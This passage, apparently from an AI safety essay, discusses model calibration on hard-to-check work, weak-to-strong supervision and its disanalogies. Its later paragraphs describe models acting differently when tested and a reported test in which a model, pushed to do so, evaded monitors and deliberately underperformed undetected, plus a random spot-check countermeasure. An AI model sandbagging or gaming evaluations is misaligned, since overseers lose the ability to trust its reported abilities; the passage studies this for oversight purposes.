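How often a model declines to answer is slightly more informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the additional answers were right about half of the time. This still doesn't show the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, because it may have stated 50% confidence in those answers.

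The most relevant observation about uncheckable work is qualitative. According to the system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic ran an exercise with teams of experts and found Claude Mythos 5.2 highly capable at reviewing literature and running analyses, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The model overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. The novelty of an idea is much harder to mark than the correctness of a calculation, so we would expect this pattern if calibration transferred poorly to work that is hard to check. But the comparison is loose, and graders' opinions of novelty are also uncertain.

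### Do today's experiments predict the superhuman case?

The case for relying on small-scale experiments is that the main mechanism doesn't depend on how capable the models are. A proper loss rewards a student for predicting its supervisor's labels, whether the supervisor is a small network or a person. Experimenters who know the true answers can also measure things that an overseer of superhuman models never could, such as which errors a student copies. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is also encouraging.

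Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and the supervision of future models that could undermine this. First, human errors may be easier for future models to imitate. Second, today's student models have read a great deal of human text in which people perform tasks like those in the experiments, which may make the right answers unusually easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. No such text exists for tasks that no person can do, so a model's knowledge may be harder to elicit on those tasks.

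With hard labels, either disanalogy would raise the student's confidence relative to its accuracy. The student copies more human errors if they are easier to imitate, and corrects fewer if its own knowledge is harder to elicit. The same training method could therefore produce underconfident students in today's experiments and overconfident students later. The size of this shift is unknown, but it would be smaller if people's errors turned out to be mostly inconsistent, because a student cannot copy inconsistent errors.

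A model may also behave differently when someone is checking, so one that could recognise a calibration test might be well calibrated only during such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, and the model deliberately underperformed in evaluations without being detected. It was following instructions rather than acting on its own initiative. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment evaluations "does not establish reliability across settings".

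Overseers can reduce that risk by waiting until the model has stated its confidence, then checking a random sample of its answers from real work. The model then cannot know which answers they will check, unless it can recognize the ones that nobody is able to check.
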